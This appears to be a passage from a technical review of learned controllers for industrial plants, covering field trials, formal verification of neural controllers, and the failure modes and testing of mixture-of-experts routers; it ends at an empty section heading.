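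In some plants, no single time step suits every decision. At the chiller sites, water flow responded within five minutes, but the chillers were allowed to switch on and off at most once every two hours, and the order of their rotation affected wear over weeks. The team's model predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so they wrote ordinary rules for the number of chillers and left the rotation order out of the project.

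### Ninety simulated days and three real ones

The Darmstadt team built their simulator from a library of thermal components and the plant's own low-level control logic, then calibrated it against plant measurements. In a two-day check, the simulator's totals were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several calibrated parameters ended up at the limits of their allowed ranges, which suggests that the model lacked something or that some measurements were wrong.

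They then compared the learned controller with the rule-based one over 90 simulated days and three days on the real network:

| Measure | Rules, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rules, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean running time of heat and power units (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
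| CO₂ emissions (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

In simulation, the learned controller cut costs by 18% compared with the old rules and kept the water slightly closer to its target, which was 70 °C during production and 55 °C when only the building needed heat. On the plant, costs were 4% higher than under the old rules, and the water fell 3.5 °C short of its target. The only advantage the controller kept was lower emissions, and that advantage shrank from 9% to about 1%.

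Lademann and colleagues say that the learned controller did less well on the plant in the first four measures. The table only partly supports this. The learned controller's units ran for longer between stops on the plant than in simulation, so wear should have been lower, and its efficiency hardly changed. The old rules' efficiency was five points better on the plant, and their cost was 0.5 ct/kWh lower, which accounts for about a quarter of the swing in relative cost. Either the simulation was inaccurate for the old controller too, or the three real days were unlike the ninety simulated ones. Simulating the old rules over the same three days would help to distinguish between these explanations.

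The controller learned an odd strategy in both settings. It used the storage tank constantly, switching often between charging and discharging, and never used the second heat and power unit. The extra water in circulation steadied the temperature, but the controller took little advantage of changing electricity prices. The team suggest three causes that could act together: the controller had no forecasts, the reward weights and delayed rewards may have favoured short-term results, and the discount factor gave too little weight to the future.

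Those causes explain why the strategy was mediocre, but not why its shortfall was nearly four times as large on the real network as in simulation. The team point to the simulator but don't identify which part of it was wrong. The controller ran stably, and the old rules were ready to take over if the buffer tank's temperature went outside its limits.

The three-day trial was too short to settle much, and it didn't cover the full weekly demand cycle that the controller had trained on. The two controllers also started from different tank temperatures, and a tank that starts hot provides some free heat. The team reduced this problem by comparing costs per kilowatt-hour instead of total reward, but couldn't remove it. There were no repeated runs to show how much the results vary by chance, so the 0.3 ct/kWh difference in cost may be due to chance, though the rise in the temperature shortfall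 is harder to dismiss.

A buyer would also want to know how the learned controller compares with something better than fixed rules. The trial's data record, *Supplementary Material Real-World Benchmarking of Control Strategies in an Industrial Energy System*, includes model predictive control and a market-based controller in which devices bid to supply heat. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) reports a longer comparison, in which each controller ran for a month in an occupied house.

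### Alternating days at the chiller sites

The chiller trials had a stronger design. They took place at a university campus and at a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. At each site, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily for three months, so both ran in similar weather and under similar demand. Luo and colleagues discarded the first two hours after each handover to limit the effect of the previous day's controller. They then compared the two controllers over hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads.

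The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within its limits about as often as the old one. Some of the saving came from running the cooling towers harder in certain conditions to make colder water for the chillers. This cut the chillers' power use by more than it raised the towers' power use.

These figures from 2022 are still good evidence that a learned controller can beat conventional rules on real equipment, but they don't show how much it would save in a full year. Both trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high load, when the equipment ran near capacity and the controller had few choices. The old controller was a fairly strong baseline because engineers had tuned it before the trial. But the learned controller also had a team fixing software and retraining the model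 every day. Savings grew over the trial, and the team couldn't tell how much of that growth came from better data, software fixes or cooler weather.

### A model that ignored its own actions

The chiller controller used a model to predict the energy use and later temperatures for each possible action, then picked the action with the best predicted result, rather than having a network choose actions directly. This only works if the model correctly predicts how each action affects the plant. Early versions didn't, even though their predictions matched the recorded data well.

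The trouble came from the old controller, which always did the same thing in the same situation. Suppose a plant's power use in kilowatts is

E = 0.5L + 40P

where L is the cooling load in tons and P is the number of pumps. If the old controller always runs one pump per 200 tons, then P = L/200, and every record also fits

E = 0.7L

exactly. A model that learns this second formula has no prediction error at all on the old data. At 400 tons with two pumps, both formulas give 280 kW. But if the controller asks what would happen with one pump, the true answer is 240 kW and the model still predicts 280. It would see no benefit in turning off any pump. Collecting more data from the same controller wouldn't help, because the load and the pumps would still change together. Holding back some of that data as a test set wouldn't expose the fault either.

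The team exposed the problem with what they called unit tests. They took a recorded situation, changed one action, held everything else fixed and compared the change in the model's prediction with the change they expected. One test moved the chillers' water temperature setpoint half a degree up and down from 42 °F. Another changed the number of running chillers. Two chillers used more power than one at about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The early models predicted no change, whatever number of chillers the team entered.

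The expected answers came from cooling experts and careful comparisons of past data, and eventually covered a few dozen relationships. The team combined the errors into one score by dividing each error by a typical size for that relationship and averaging the results. This score, rather than ordinary prediction error, became the main test of whether to deploy a new model.

The team improved the score by giving each part of the model only the inputs that physically affected its output. The model still didn't capture some relationships, such as the effect of the condenser water pumps. The team then trained it only on data from the learned controller's own trials, which included far more varied actions, although they had about ten times as much data from the old controller. They accepted some changes that made the ordinary prediction error worse. They couldn't run enough side-by-side trials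 to measure how much each change contributed to the final savings.

The tests depend on knowing the right answer. They work well for chillers because engineers understand the physics, but they would be weaker for a process with effects that nobody has measured. A plant running such a process may need small experiments, such as changing one pump while the load stays steady, before its training data is good enough.

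### What a formal proof covers

Unlike testing, which checks only some situations, formal verification can cover every situation in a stated range, but only for a mathematical model of the plant. Engineers specify the model, the starting states and the forbidden states. For each step, the verifier computes the reachable set, meaning every state the model could be in after that step. If none of these sets contains a forbidden state, the controller is safe in that model for the steps covered.

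For example, let d be the difference between a reactor's temperature and its 80 °C target, which must stay within 5 degrees. In the plant model, the next value of d is 0.9d + u, where u is the effect of the controller's command. Suppose the verifier proves that the network's u is always within 0.2 of −d. The next value of d is then between −0.1d − 0.2 and −0.1d + 0.2. A reactor that starts within 5 degrees of the target will be within 0.7 degrees after one step and 0.27 after two. Every step that starts in the safe range also ends in it, so the reactor can never leave that range.

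Now suppose the real valve has twice the effect it has in the model. From 5 degrees too hot, the next deviation is 0.9 × 5 + 2u, which is between 5.1 and 5.9 degrees too cold. The swings then grow, even though the proof was correct, because it assumed the valve's effect in the model.

Exact reachable sets are usually too complicated to compute, so verifiers use simpler shapes, such as boxes, that are certain to contain them. A box may overlap a forbidden state only because it is too big. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, stress that an inconclusive result doesn't mean the controller is unsafe. The verifier can split the problem into smaller pieces and try again, though this takes more computing.

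Similar tools can prove stability. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains the standard method, which is to find a function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else and smaller after every step. In the reactor example, d² would work except within about 0.2 degrees of the target. The verifier checks that the function decreases from every state in the range, not just those tested.

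The networks in these proofs are still small. Akinwande and colleagues compared six verifiers on 12 tasks from a 2025 competition. The simulated systems had 2 to 12 state variables, and the controllers ranged from two layers of 25 neurons to a single layer of 500 or two layers of 256. Their own tool did best, proving the required property in six of the eight tasks where the property was true and computing reachable sets for the other four tasks. One proof took half a second and another more than 14 minutes. None of the six tools could handle a quadrotor drone whose network had only three layers of 64 neurons, or a spacecraft with four state variables, so the number of neurons isn't the only obstacle.

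The size of network that could be analysed had not increased greatly by mid-2026. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* that that year's competition kept the same benchmarks and that very large networks remain out of reach. *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners* (2025) had put the practical limit for this kind of analysis at hundreds of neurons. Bigger networks can sometimes be analysed when the plant is very simple. Akinwande and colleagues also tried a braking system that reads images but has only two state variables, distance and speed. They settled 1,116 of the 3,868 regions that an earlier method had left undecided.

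One competition benchmark, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, resembles expert routing. It has nine small networks, and the last advice it gave the pilot determines which one runs next. That rule is fixed, but if the router were learned, the proof would also have to cover the boundaries where it switches between networks.

For a plant owner, the main weakness of these proofs is that the model may not match the equipment. Engineers can add a range of possible disturbances to cover modelling errors, but a wider range makes the proof harder and won't cover a mechanism they forgot. The proof covers sensor faults and delays only if the model includes them. Many proofs also cover only a short period, such as five seconds in the competition's cruise-control task. A controller that retrains every day, as the chiller model did, would need a new proof each time.

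### Tests before deployment

The tests below run roughly from cheap to expensive. Fixing a fault at one step usually means repeating the earlier ones.

1. Replay recorded plant data through the controller's input software. This catches stuck sensors, wrong units, missing values and signals that arrive too late to use.
2. Apply the full set of constraints to past situations. Conflicting rules will leave some situations with no permitted action, and overly strict rules will forbid sensible things that the old controller did.
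3. Run the old controller in the simulator with the demand, weather and starting conditions of a recorded period. If the results don't match the plant's records, the simulator is wrong, and the engineers have learned this without involving the new controller.
4. Change one action at a time in the predictive model and compare the result with known physics. A model that has learned only the old controller's habits will fail here even if its prediction error is low.
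5. Compare the reward with cost, temperature, wear and limit violations, each measured separately and hour by hour. Reward hacking shows up as a rising reward with no matching improvement in the plant measures.
6. Investigate any result that looks too good by repeating the same moves with a simple script. If the script also gets free heat or an impossibly fast response, the fault is in the simulator.
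7. Test the policy in altered simulators, with slower valves, longer delays, noisy sensors, worn equipment and seasons that were missing from training. Xu and Tran (2025), in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, warn that learned controllers can be sensitive to model mismatch, and this test finds the ones that work only in the exact model they trained on.
8. If the network is small enough, verify it over the whole permitted range, including a margin for modelling error. This can find rare combinations of states that random testing missed.
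9. Run the finished software on the real control hardware, connected to a simulated plant. This is the last chance to find timing errors, lost messages and commands that the hardware interprets differently before they can move a real valve.

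## How routing between experts goes wrong

A router can fail even when every expert is sound. It can flip between two experts that score almost equally, score the wrong expert far above the right one, or send everything to the same expert. These three faults can affect a small controller running on its own computer. Two more occur mostly in large models on shared servers, where other users' requests can use up an expert's capacity and rounding can make two machines choose different experts for the same input. The evidence comes from theory, simulation, robots, and image and language models. None of the studies below reports an industrial incident traced to a router.

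### Jumps at ties

In the three-expert reactor example, the start-up expert leads the steady-running expert by 4 − 4T − 4.5F. At a feed flow of 0.4, that lead reaches zero at T = 0.55. The output of top-1 routing is discontinuous there, so even a tiny change in temperature across that point makes the valve jump.

*Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies the boundaries where any router with linear scores switches between experts. An input will almost never land exactly on a boundary, so what matters is how much of the input space lies close to one. The share within a small distance ε of a tie between two experts shrinks roughly in proportion to ε. For ties among three experts it shrinks with ε², so nearly all the trouble comes from ties between two.

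The paper, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML, also gives a bound on how soon a randomly drifting input will reach a boundary. Take each pair of a selected and an unselected expert, and divide the gap between their scores by the standard deviation of that gap's random change in one unit of time. Let r be the smallest result. Then

P(exit by t) ≥ 2(1 − Φ(r/√t))

where "exit" means that the set of selected experts changes, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Random drift over a time t typically moves the gap by √t units, so 1 − Φ(r/√t) is the chance that the gap is past zero at time t. A path that has touched zero is equally likely to end on either side of it, which is why the chance of having touched it is twice as large. The formula is a lower bound because the input may cross some other boundary first.

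Suppose the reactor is at T = 0.475, where the start-up expert leads by 0.3, and the temperature wanders by about 0.025 in a minute. The lead changes four times as fast as the temperature, so it wanders by about 0.1 in a minute, and r = 0.3/0.1 = 3. The chance that the router has switched at least once is about 0.3% after one minute, 32% after nine minutes, 50% after about 20 minutes and 76% after 100 minutes.

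If the temperature is fixed, the margin is three standard deviations of the sensor noise, and the errors in successive readings are independent, each reading has a 0.135% chance of selecting the wrong expert. At one reading a second, that makes about 117 wrong selections a day, most of them lasting one second. A wider margin helps much more against this noise than against drift. Widening it from three standard deviations to five cuts the wrong selections to about one every 40 days, but under drift it only moves the 50% point from 20 minutes to 55.

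A real plant falls somewhere between the two cases. Feedback limits how far the reactor temperature drifts from its setpoint, but it has no effect on the weather or the slow fouling of a heat exchanger. The bound also covers only random drift. A start-up ramp moves steadily in one direction and will cross the boundary at a predictable time.

The size of the jump depends on how much the experts' outputs differ at the boundary. Tran Huu and colleagues demonstrated a jump in a small image classifier with 32 experts and top-4 routing. They moved an input across a boundary in smaller and smaller steps, and the difference in output didn't shrink towards zero. They had picked the input because it had a large jump, so the test confirms that jumps exist in trained models but doesn't show how big they typically are.

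Soft mixing removes the jump but can leave a steep slope. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts* (Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues, 2022) gives a formula for the sensitivity that the router adds. When two experts have equal weight, this is one quarter of the difference between their outputs times the difference between the slopes of their scores. For the reactor that is ¼ × 40 × 4, or 40 percentage points of valve opening per unit of temperature. A rise of 0.1 therefore moves the valve by 4 points, as it did in the earlier example. If training had made the router's weights ten times larger, the slope at equal weight would be ten times steeper and soft mixing would behave almost like a switch.

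*Energy-Score Stabilized Attentive Mixture-Density Policy* (2026) reports a similar problem on a physical robot arm, which vibrated during a grasping experiment, probably because sensor noise made the mixing weights fluctuate rapidly. A different formula for the weights slowed the transitions and reduced the vibration, but the arm then grasped fewer objects because it reacted too slowly. *RPG* (2026), a study of humanoid robots that fight, adds a training penalty for rapid changes between experts to avoid the same problem. Switching can also reduce performance when each policy is good at its own job. In a simulation by D'Souza and colleagues, a controller that switched abruptly between two trained policies did worse than one of those policies alone.

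On a plant, this fault appears as a command that alternates between the same few values while the measurements hardly move. A sticking valve can also make a loop cycle, so engineers need a log of the selected experts and the routing margin to tell the two faults apart.

### Misrouting under noise and unfamiliar inputs

A router can choose the wrong expert even when the choice isn't close to a tie. Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026), in *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, proved that a sparse model can handle noise better than a dense one, meaning a single network that uses all its parameters on every input. In their mathematical model, each kind of input has its signal in its own set of features, while noise affects every feature. The dense model picks up noise from features that are irrelevant to the current input, whereas the sparse model reads only the selected expert's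 features.

For example, a plant might have two equally common operating modes, each with its own sensor. The model has to predict the true signal at the active mode's sensor, which has a variance of 1. The other sensor has no signal, and both have noise with a variance of 0.25. The best dense linear model has a mean squared error of 0.33, and the best sparse one has 0.20. Sun and colleagues prove that the sparse model never does worse in this setting if the router is always right. Its advantage can also survive extra noise that appears after training, if the signal is strong enough.

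The dense model can become more accurate than the sparse one when the router is wrong. Suppose the idle sensor picks up interference twice as large as a normal signal, and the router selects that sensor's expert. The sparse model then uses the interference instead of the real signal, and its error rises to 3.7, while the dense model still uses the real signal and its error rises only to 2.1. If more than about 8% of inputs are like this, the dense model is better on average. Sun and colleagues give general formulas for such a case, but say that the formulas are hard to compare directly and that the dense model is better only in certain situations.

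A proof that a simple classifier can learn to separate the groups from a practical number of samples supports the assumption of a near-perfect router. The assumption is plausible for operating modes that differ sharply, but less so for a start-up that blends gradually into steady running, which is also when the router is most likely to choose the wrong expert.

The experiments mostly agree with the theory. Under the heaviest noise in an image-recognition test, a sparse model kept 59.7% accuracy and a dense one 46.6%, although they were almost equal on clean images. But the sparse model received higher-resolution images (384 pixels across, compared with 224), so routing may not explain the whole gap. In a test on features from a small language model, the sparse version lost less accuracy than all three dense alternatives on three datasets, but more than any of them on a fourth.

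Studies of language models seem to disagree about how fragile routers are. *Variational Routing* (2026) added tiny random changes to a model's internal representation of each token and found that the selected experts changed sharply, especially in the first two layers. But *Output Dilution* (2026) found that the router was the component least sensitive to noise. In 8 of one model's 16 layers, the damage stayed below the study's threshold even when the noise was about 20 times the typical size of the router's scores.

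The two results are compatible because the first study counted changed selections and the second measured damage to what the model computes. Selections can change a lot without much damage if the experts do similar work, or if their combined output is small compared with the rest of the signal, as it was in the first nine layers of the *Output Dilution* model. Puigcerver and colleagues saw a similar pattern in image models, where deliberate attacks very often changed which experts handled an image, yet the sparse models stayed more accurate than dense models that used the same amount of computation.

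Large models tolerate misrouting because many of their experts are partly interchangeable. That is little reassurance to a plant owner, since the reactor's experts are useful precisely because they differ. For example, sending a start-up to the steady-running expert opens the valve 40 points too far.

Unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect than noise. The softmax weights always sum to one, so the router cannot signal that none of the experts fits. With linear scores, the margin between the top two experts can grow as the input moves away from the training data. Suppose the reactor overheats to T = 1, which never happened in training, with the feed flow still at 0.4. The steady-running expert scores 2.8, the start-up expert 1.0 and the shutdown expert 0. The router picks the steady-running expert by a margin of 1.8, nine times the margin at the original operating point, and the coolant valve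 opens to 60% when the reactor needs full cooling.

A low margin is therefore a good warning of jumps but a poor test for misrouting. Better signs of misrouting are a selected expert that doesn't match the mode the operators know the plant is in, or control that gets worse while the margin stays wide.

### Collapse onto one expert

A router can also stop dividing the work between experts. An expert that the router favours early gets more training, improves, and then scores higher still. *Router Drift Control* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that, under sparse routing, an expert not selected for an input gets no direct training from it.

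*Softmax Routing Dynamics in Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Xu, Deng and Zeng, 2026) explains why a neglected expert recovers so slowly. In a router with two experts, the neglected one has a small softmax weight, x. Training adjusts the scores in proportion to their effect on the error, which is roughly proportional to x. The softmax then turns the change in scores into a change in weight, multiplying it by roughly x again. The weight therefore grows at a rate proportional to x², and the recovery time is proportional to 1/x. An expert whose weight has fallen to 0.1% needs about ten times as long to recover as one at 1%, even if it is now the better choice. In one of the paper's models, where the experts also keep learning, the collapse eventually fades but can outlast a training run.

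*More Experts, Worse Dynamics* (Pandey, 2026) tested whether experts would specialise when a signal switches between regimes. Each artificial sequence had 500 steps of chaotic motion, 500 of steady oscillation and 300 dominated by noise. Models with one, two, four or eight softly mixed experts had to predict the next value, and Pandey repeated the main runs with five random seeds. For the first 15 passes through the data, training also pushed the router towards the correct regime labels, with decreasing strength. Even so, the four-expert model ended up sending most steps of all three regimes to the same expert.

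The extra experts didn't reliably improve the predictions. The model with four experts had a mean error of 0.0283, compared with 0.0258 for the model with one, despite having four times the capacity. The difference could easily be chance (p = 0.53), and the four-expert model did better on two of the five seeds. The clearer result is that its error varied ten times as much from seed to seed, so a team that trained it only once could get a good or a bad model by luck.

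Four experts cut the error on the chaotic regime by 61%, but the predictions became less realistic. Pandey plotted each value against the value 17 steps earlier. For the true signal, this plot traces a folded loop. The single expert partly reproduced the folds, while the four-expert model produced a smooth, shrunken curve without the fine structure.

Mean squared error can reward this kind of flattening. Suppose the true signal is a sine wave that swings between −1 and 1. A forecast with the right shape, but a quarter of a cycle late, has a mean squared error of 1. A flat line at zero has an error of only 0.5, although it misses every swing. A controller that relied on the flat forecast would not prepare for the next peak.

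The way this model combined its experts made the flattening worse. Each expert was a rule for updating an internal state, and the router averaged the rules themselves. Suppose two rules both keep 99% of an oscillation's size at each step, but one advances its phase 60 degrees more than the other. Their average keeps only 86% at each step, because the two partly cancel. After ten steps, either rule alone leaves 90% of the oscillation, but the average leaves 21%.

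Pandey also trained a version with the correct regime labels throughout. Compared with a single expert, its error was 65% lower on the chaotic regime but 65% higher on the oscillation and 17% higher on the noise, and it did worse overall. Pandey therefore argues that the collapse was a symptom of averaging incompatible rules, which did more harm than relying on one, so training favoured a single rule. Mixing the experts' predictions instead of their rules reduced the error, but it was still higher than a single expert's.

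This result is a warning about one particular design more than about expert routing in general. The data was synthetic, the experts were linear, no controller acted on the predictions, and the router used soft mixing instead of top-k selection. D'Souza and colleagues' top-k router learned without labels to use different experts for very different conditions, so collapse isn't inevitable.

Engineers can spot a collapse by comparing expert use with the plant's operating mode. One expert dominating through start-up, steady running and shutdown suggests a collapse, but an expert that takes 98% of the weight in a single mode may be the right one for that mode. Balanced use across all the experts doesn't prove that the router works properly, because a router that sent a random third of each mode's inputs to each of three experts would also look balanced.

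### Experts that run out of room

A server that runs a large model usually processes many requests together in a batch. Some systems give each expert a fixed number of slots per batch so that no expert holds up the others. He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, write the limit as

C = γ · tk/n

where t is the number of tokens in the batch, k is how many experts each token uses, n is the number of experts, and γ sets how much slack there is. With 80 tokens, eight experts and two experts per token, the average load is 20. If γ is 1.5, each expert has 30 slots. When 45 tokens select the same expert, 15 of them lose its contribution.

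*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a simple router that goes through the batch in order and ignores assignments that exceed an expert's limit. Whether a token gets its expert can then depend on other users' requests in the same batch. A system can instead divert the overflow to experts with spare capacity on the same device. This avoids wasting capacity but gives the token an expert that the router hadn't ranked highest.

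Dropping tokens can reduce accuracy substantially. In a comparison by He and colleagues, a language model averaged 64.0% on eight benchmarks with no limit. When the system dropped the tokens that arrived last, the average fell to 60.8% with γ = 2 and 55.1% with γ = 1.5. When it dropped the tokens with the lowest router scores instead, the average was 64.0% with γ = 2 and 63.1% with γ = 1.5, so the rule for choosing which tokens to drop mattered more than the limit.

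*From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023) reports that some models with very many experts dropped up to about 25% of tokens entirely. *OpenMoE* (2024) found that tokens late in a sequence were dropped most often, because earlier ones had already filled the experts, and that far more tokens were dropped on multilingual text and instructions than on ordinary training data. This would be a problem for an agent that supervises a plant, since its prompt might begin with lengthy standing instructions and end with the latest readings.

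Many current models drop no tokens during use, so overload causes delay instead. A layer can't finish until its busiest expert does, and He et al. measured experts with more than seven times the average load. A few extra seconds hardly matter to an agent that revises a setpoint every half hour, but they could make a direct valve command useless. Signs of overload are answers that get slower or worse when the server is busy, even though the plant data hasn't changed.

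### Rounding and near-ties

Computers round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right, it rounds 1.004 down to 1.00 twice and ends at 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 1.008 and rounds up to 1.01. If this total is one expert's score and another expert scores 1.00, the two experts tie under the first order, but the first expert scores higher under the second.

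In most calculations, a small numerical difference changes the output only slightly, but in a router it can change which expert is selected. *Miles v0.1* (2026), a report on software for training language models, gives an example in which one program selects experts 2 and 7 for a token and another, with the same weights, selects 2 and 8.

In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often routers choose different experts for the same text. They ran Qwen3-30B-A3B on 2,048 maths problems in the program that generates its answers, then passed the same text through the program that trains it. About 10% of the routers chose differently, and 94% of tokens got a different expert in at least one layer. When they made the training program reuse the generating program's choices, the divergence between the two programs'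 output probabilities fell by half, almost to the level of a smaller model without experts, so routing caused most of the extra divergence.

This matters for reinforcement learning because training may update experts that didn't produce the rewarded behaviour. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the recorded selections as the most important change its developers made for stable reinforcement learning with experts.

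Differences can arise on a single machine too. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server may give identical results for identical batches, yet answer a request differently when other requests share its batch, because the software adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Changing server load is the main reason hosted language models give varying answers even with random sampling turned off, according to a Thinking Machines Lab post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. This happens on ordinary processors as well as graphics chips. Preventing it can slow the server, and *IsoMoE* (2026) cites a case in which a deterministic mode cut throughput by up to 52%.

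The number format largely determines how close two scores must be for a numerical disturbance to reverse their order. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) found that the disturbance was 8 times as large in bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, as in the more precise float16, and 8,192 times as large in float16 as in 32-bit numbers. Karim (2026), in *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic*, gives a simple safety condition: if no score is off by more than ε, two scores more than 2ε apart can't switch order, because the leading score can fall by at most ε and its rival can rise by at most ε.

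Replaying the same recorded input and comparing which experts the router selects will expose the fault. Jin and colleagues show that two different selections can produce identical results for one input, so comparing only the final outputs may miss it.

### A small controller and a shared model

For a controller with a few experts on its own hardware, the main concerns are jumps, misrouting and collapse. It handles one input at a time, so other inputs can't use up its experts' capacity. Rounding is usually negligible too, because sensor noise will flip a near-tie between experts long before rounding does. In the reactor example with 32-bit numbers, the rounding error in a score is around 0.0000001, while a temperature error of 0.001 shifts the gap between the two leading experts by 0.004.

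Compressing the controller to fit a cheap industrial processor can change that. If scores from −8 to 8 are stored in 256 levels, each step is about 0.06, and the reactor's two leading scores will tie exactly over a band of temperatures. The software's rule for breaking ties then decides the valve position. A controller and its identical backup can also disagree near a tie if they read separate thermometers. One may output a valve position of 20% and the other 60%, although neither is broken.

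A large shared model can have all five faults, and the plant's owner may see only its answers, not the router's scores or the rest of the batch. The same plant data could then produce a different setpoint request on a busy afternoon than it did in testing, and nothing in the plant's own records would show why.

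## Testing a router and repairing it

Engineers can look for most of these faults before the router controls a valve if the software records enough data. At each time step, it should store every expert's score and proposed output, the experts selected, the command sent, the plant's operating mode and the measurements that followed. With only three experts, running the unselected ones to record their outputs takes very little computation. For an agent built on a hosted language model, the owner can usually only check how much its requests vary when it repeatedly gets the same plant data.

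The tests below run from those that need only recorded data to those that need a simulator or many recorded outcomes. Nearly all the published results come from language models, and the rest come from image and text classifiers. A plant owner can use the same methods but has to produce new results.

### Margins on recorded data

An engineer can test a router by replaying at least one full cycle of operation, including start-ups, shutdowns and load changes, and calculating the routing margin (the gap between the two leading scores) at every step. Doubling all of a router's weights doubles its margins without moving any boundary, so the raw margin means little until it is divided by its standard deviation while the plant holds steady, which mostly reflects sensor noise. In the reactor example, a standard deviation of 0.005 in the temperature reading produces a standard deviation of 0.02 in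 the margin, so a margin of 0.2 is ten standard deviations.

Separate plots of the results for each mode, and a log of how far the command would move if the selection changed, show which near-ties matter. A near-tie between experts that propose 58% and 60% is harmless. A cluster of near-ties in steady running between experts that are 40 points apart is a serious problem, because the plant will spend days in that region. A start-up has to cross the boundary once, so near-ties during start-up matter only if the router switches back and forth.

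The tester then adds noise to the recorded measurements and counts how many selections change. *Variational Routing* did this with a language model and measured the overlap between two selections as the number of experts they shared divided by the number that appeared in either. The overlap was 0.938 at the lowest noise level, 0.924 at twice that level, 0.614 at five times and 0.532 at ten times. The router would have seemed stable if it had been tested only at the first two levels.

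Two statistics from Xu and colleagues show whether the router separates the modes. Let P_ki be the share of routing weight that expert i gets in mode k, let P̄_i be its average over the K modes, and calculate

S = (1/K) Σₖ Σᵢ | P_ki − P̄_i |

The tester also counts D, the number of different experts that lead in at least one mode. If three modes each have their own expert, S is 4/3 and D is 3. A router that has collapsed onto one expert has S = 0 and D = 1. S is also 0 for the balanced router that splits every mode into random thirds.

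Neither statistic detects a router that swaps the start-up and shutdown experts, so somebody has to check by name that each mode goes to the right expert. A wide margin doesn't show that the expert is right either, since the overheated reactor had one with the wrong expert.

### Removing one expert at a time

An engineer can test a router by blocking one expert so that the router can't select it, replaying the data, and logging how much the command changes in each mode, then repeating this for each of the other experts. Blocking an expert that specialises properly should change the command a lot in that expert's own mode and little in the others. If blocking one expert makes the commands much worse in every mode, the router has probably collapsed onto that expert.

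No change at all is also a warning, and this test would have found a fault in the reactor example. The start-up expert scores 4 − 2T − 2.5F and the shutdown expert scores 1 − 2.5F, so the start-up expert leads by 3 − 2T. Because T never exceeds 1, that lead is always at least 1, and top-1 routing would never select the shutdown expert, even during a shutdown.

If two experts can stand in for each other, blocking either one alone will make it look unnecessary, so it helps to block them in pairs as well. An expert for a rare mode will look unused if the data doesn't include that mode, and an engineer who deletes it may not discover the mistake until an emergency. Blocking an expert also shows only what the present controller depends on, and a controller retrained with fewer experts might do just as well.

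### Forcing the wrong expert

Every router will sometimes choose badly, so the owner should know how much damage a bad choice does. *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training* (Teng, Li and Wen, 2026) ranked a language model's experts for each token and ran the middle-ranked ones instead of the top ones. The average loss rose from 3.187 to 7.249, which is equivalent to going from about 24 equally likely choices for each token to about 1,400.

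For a plant, this test is best run in a simulator. The tester forces the second-ranked expert for one step, then ten steps, then a whole start-up, and logs the peak temperature, the time outside limits and the time to recover. It is a bad sign if a single wrong step breaks a limit, or if the plant doesn't recover once the router resumes choosing experts. Language-model loss can't show the second problem because the test text stays the same whatever the model predicts, whereas a wrong action in a plant changes the measurements the router uses next.

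Specialist models that are good at their own tasks will perform badly on each other's, so a large rise in error with the wrong specialist isn't a fault in itself. Whether the plant stays within its limits is a better pass criterion. The test also measures only how serious a routing mistake is, not how often the router makes one.

### Trying the routes not taken

To estimate how often the router chooses badly, compare its choice with alternatives that use the same amount of computation. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* did this for correct solutions to hard maths problems. For each token, the researchers ran the router's chosen set of experts and 32 other sets of the same size, drawn from the 32 highest-scoring experts. They then compared the probabilities that the 33 sets gave to the token that actually came next. They called a token "confident" if the alternatives gave it an average probability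 above 90%, and "fragile" if the average was 50% or less. These are the results for the last layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B:

| | Confident | Ambiguous | Fragile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tokens | 78.7% | 14.3% | 6.9% |
| Router's choice was the best of 33 | 51.9% | 1.5% | 0.8% |
| Probability with the router's choice | 99.6% | 77.9% | 40.2% |
| Probability with the best choice | 99.8% | 88.9% | 60.6% |

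On fragile tokens, the router picked the best of 33 less often than a random pick would, which is about 3% of the time. But its choice was in the top ten 36.7% of the time, slightly above the 30% expected by chance. The router was therefore close to uninformative on the hardest tokens, rather than systematically wrong.

The other three models showed the same pattern, with gaps on fragile tokens of 11.8, 20.8 and 24.9 percentage points. These gaps overstate what a better router could gain, because the researchers picked the best set after seeing the answer, and one of 33 attempts will often do well by luck. The explanation for the weakness is still convincing, because training measures the loss only for the experts that ran and so gives the router no signal that another set would have done better.

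A controller with three experts and top-1 routing has only three choices to compare, but plant records contain the results of only one. The other two have to be run in a simulator from the same recorded state, long enough for their actions to take effect. Recording how the router's choice and the best choice perform, by operating mode and difficulty, can reveal a gap concentrated in start-ups or at high load, which an average over the whole year would hide. An error in the simulator can make a bad expert look good, and the comparison can't show when all the experts handle a situation badly.

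### Calibration when conditions change

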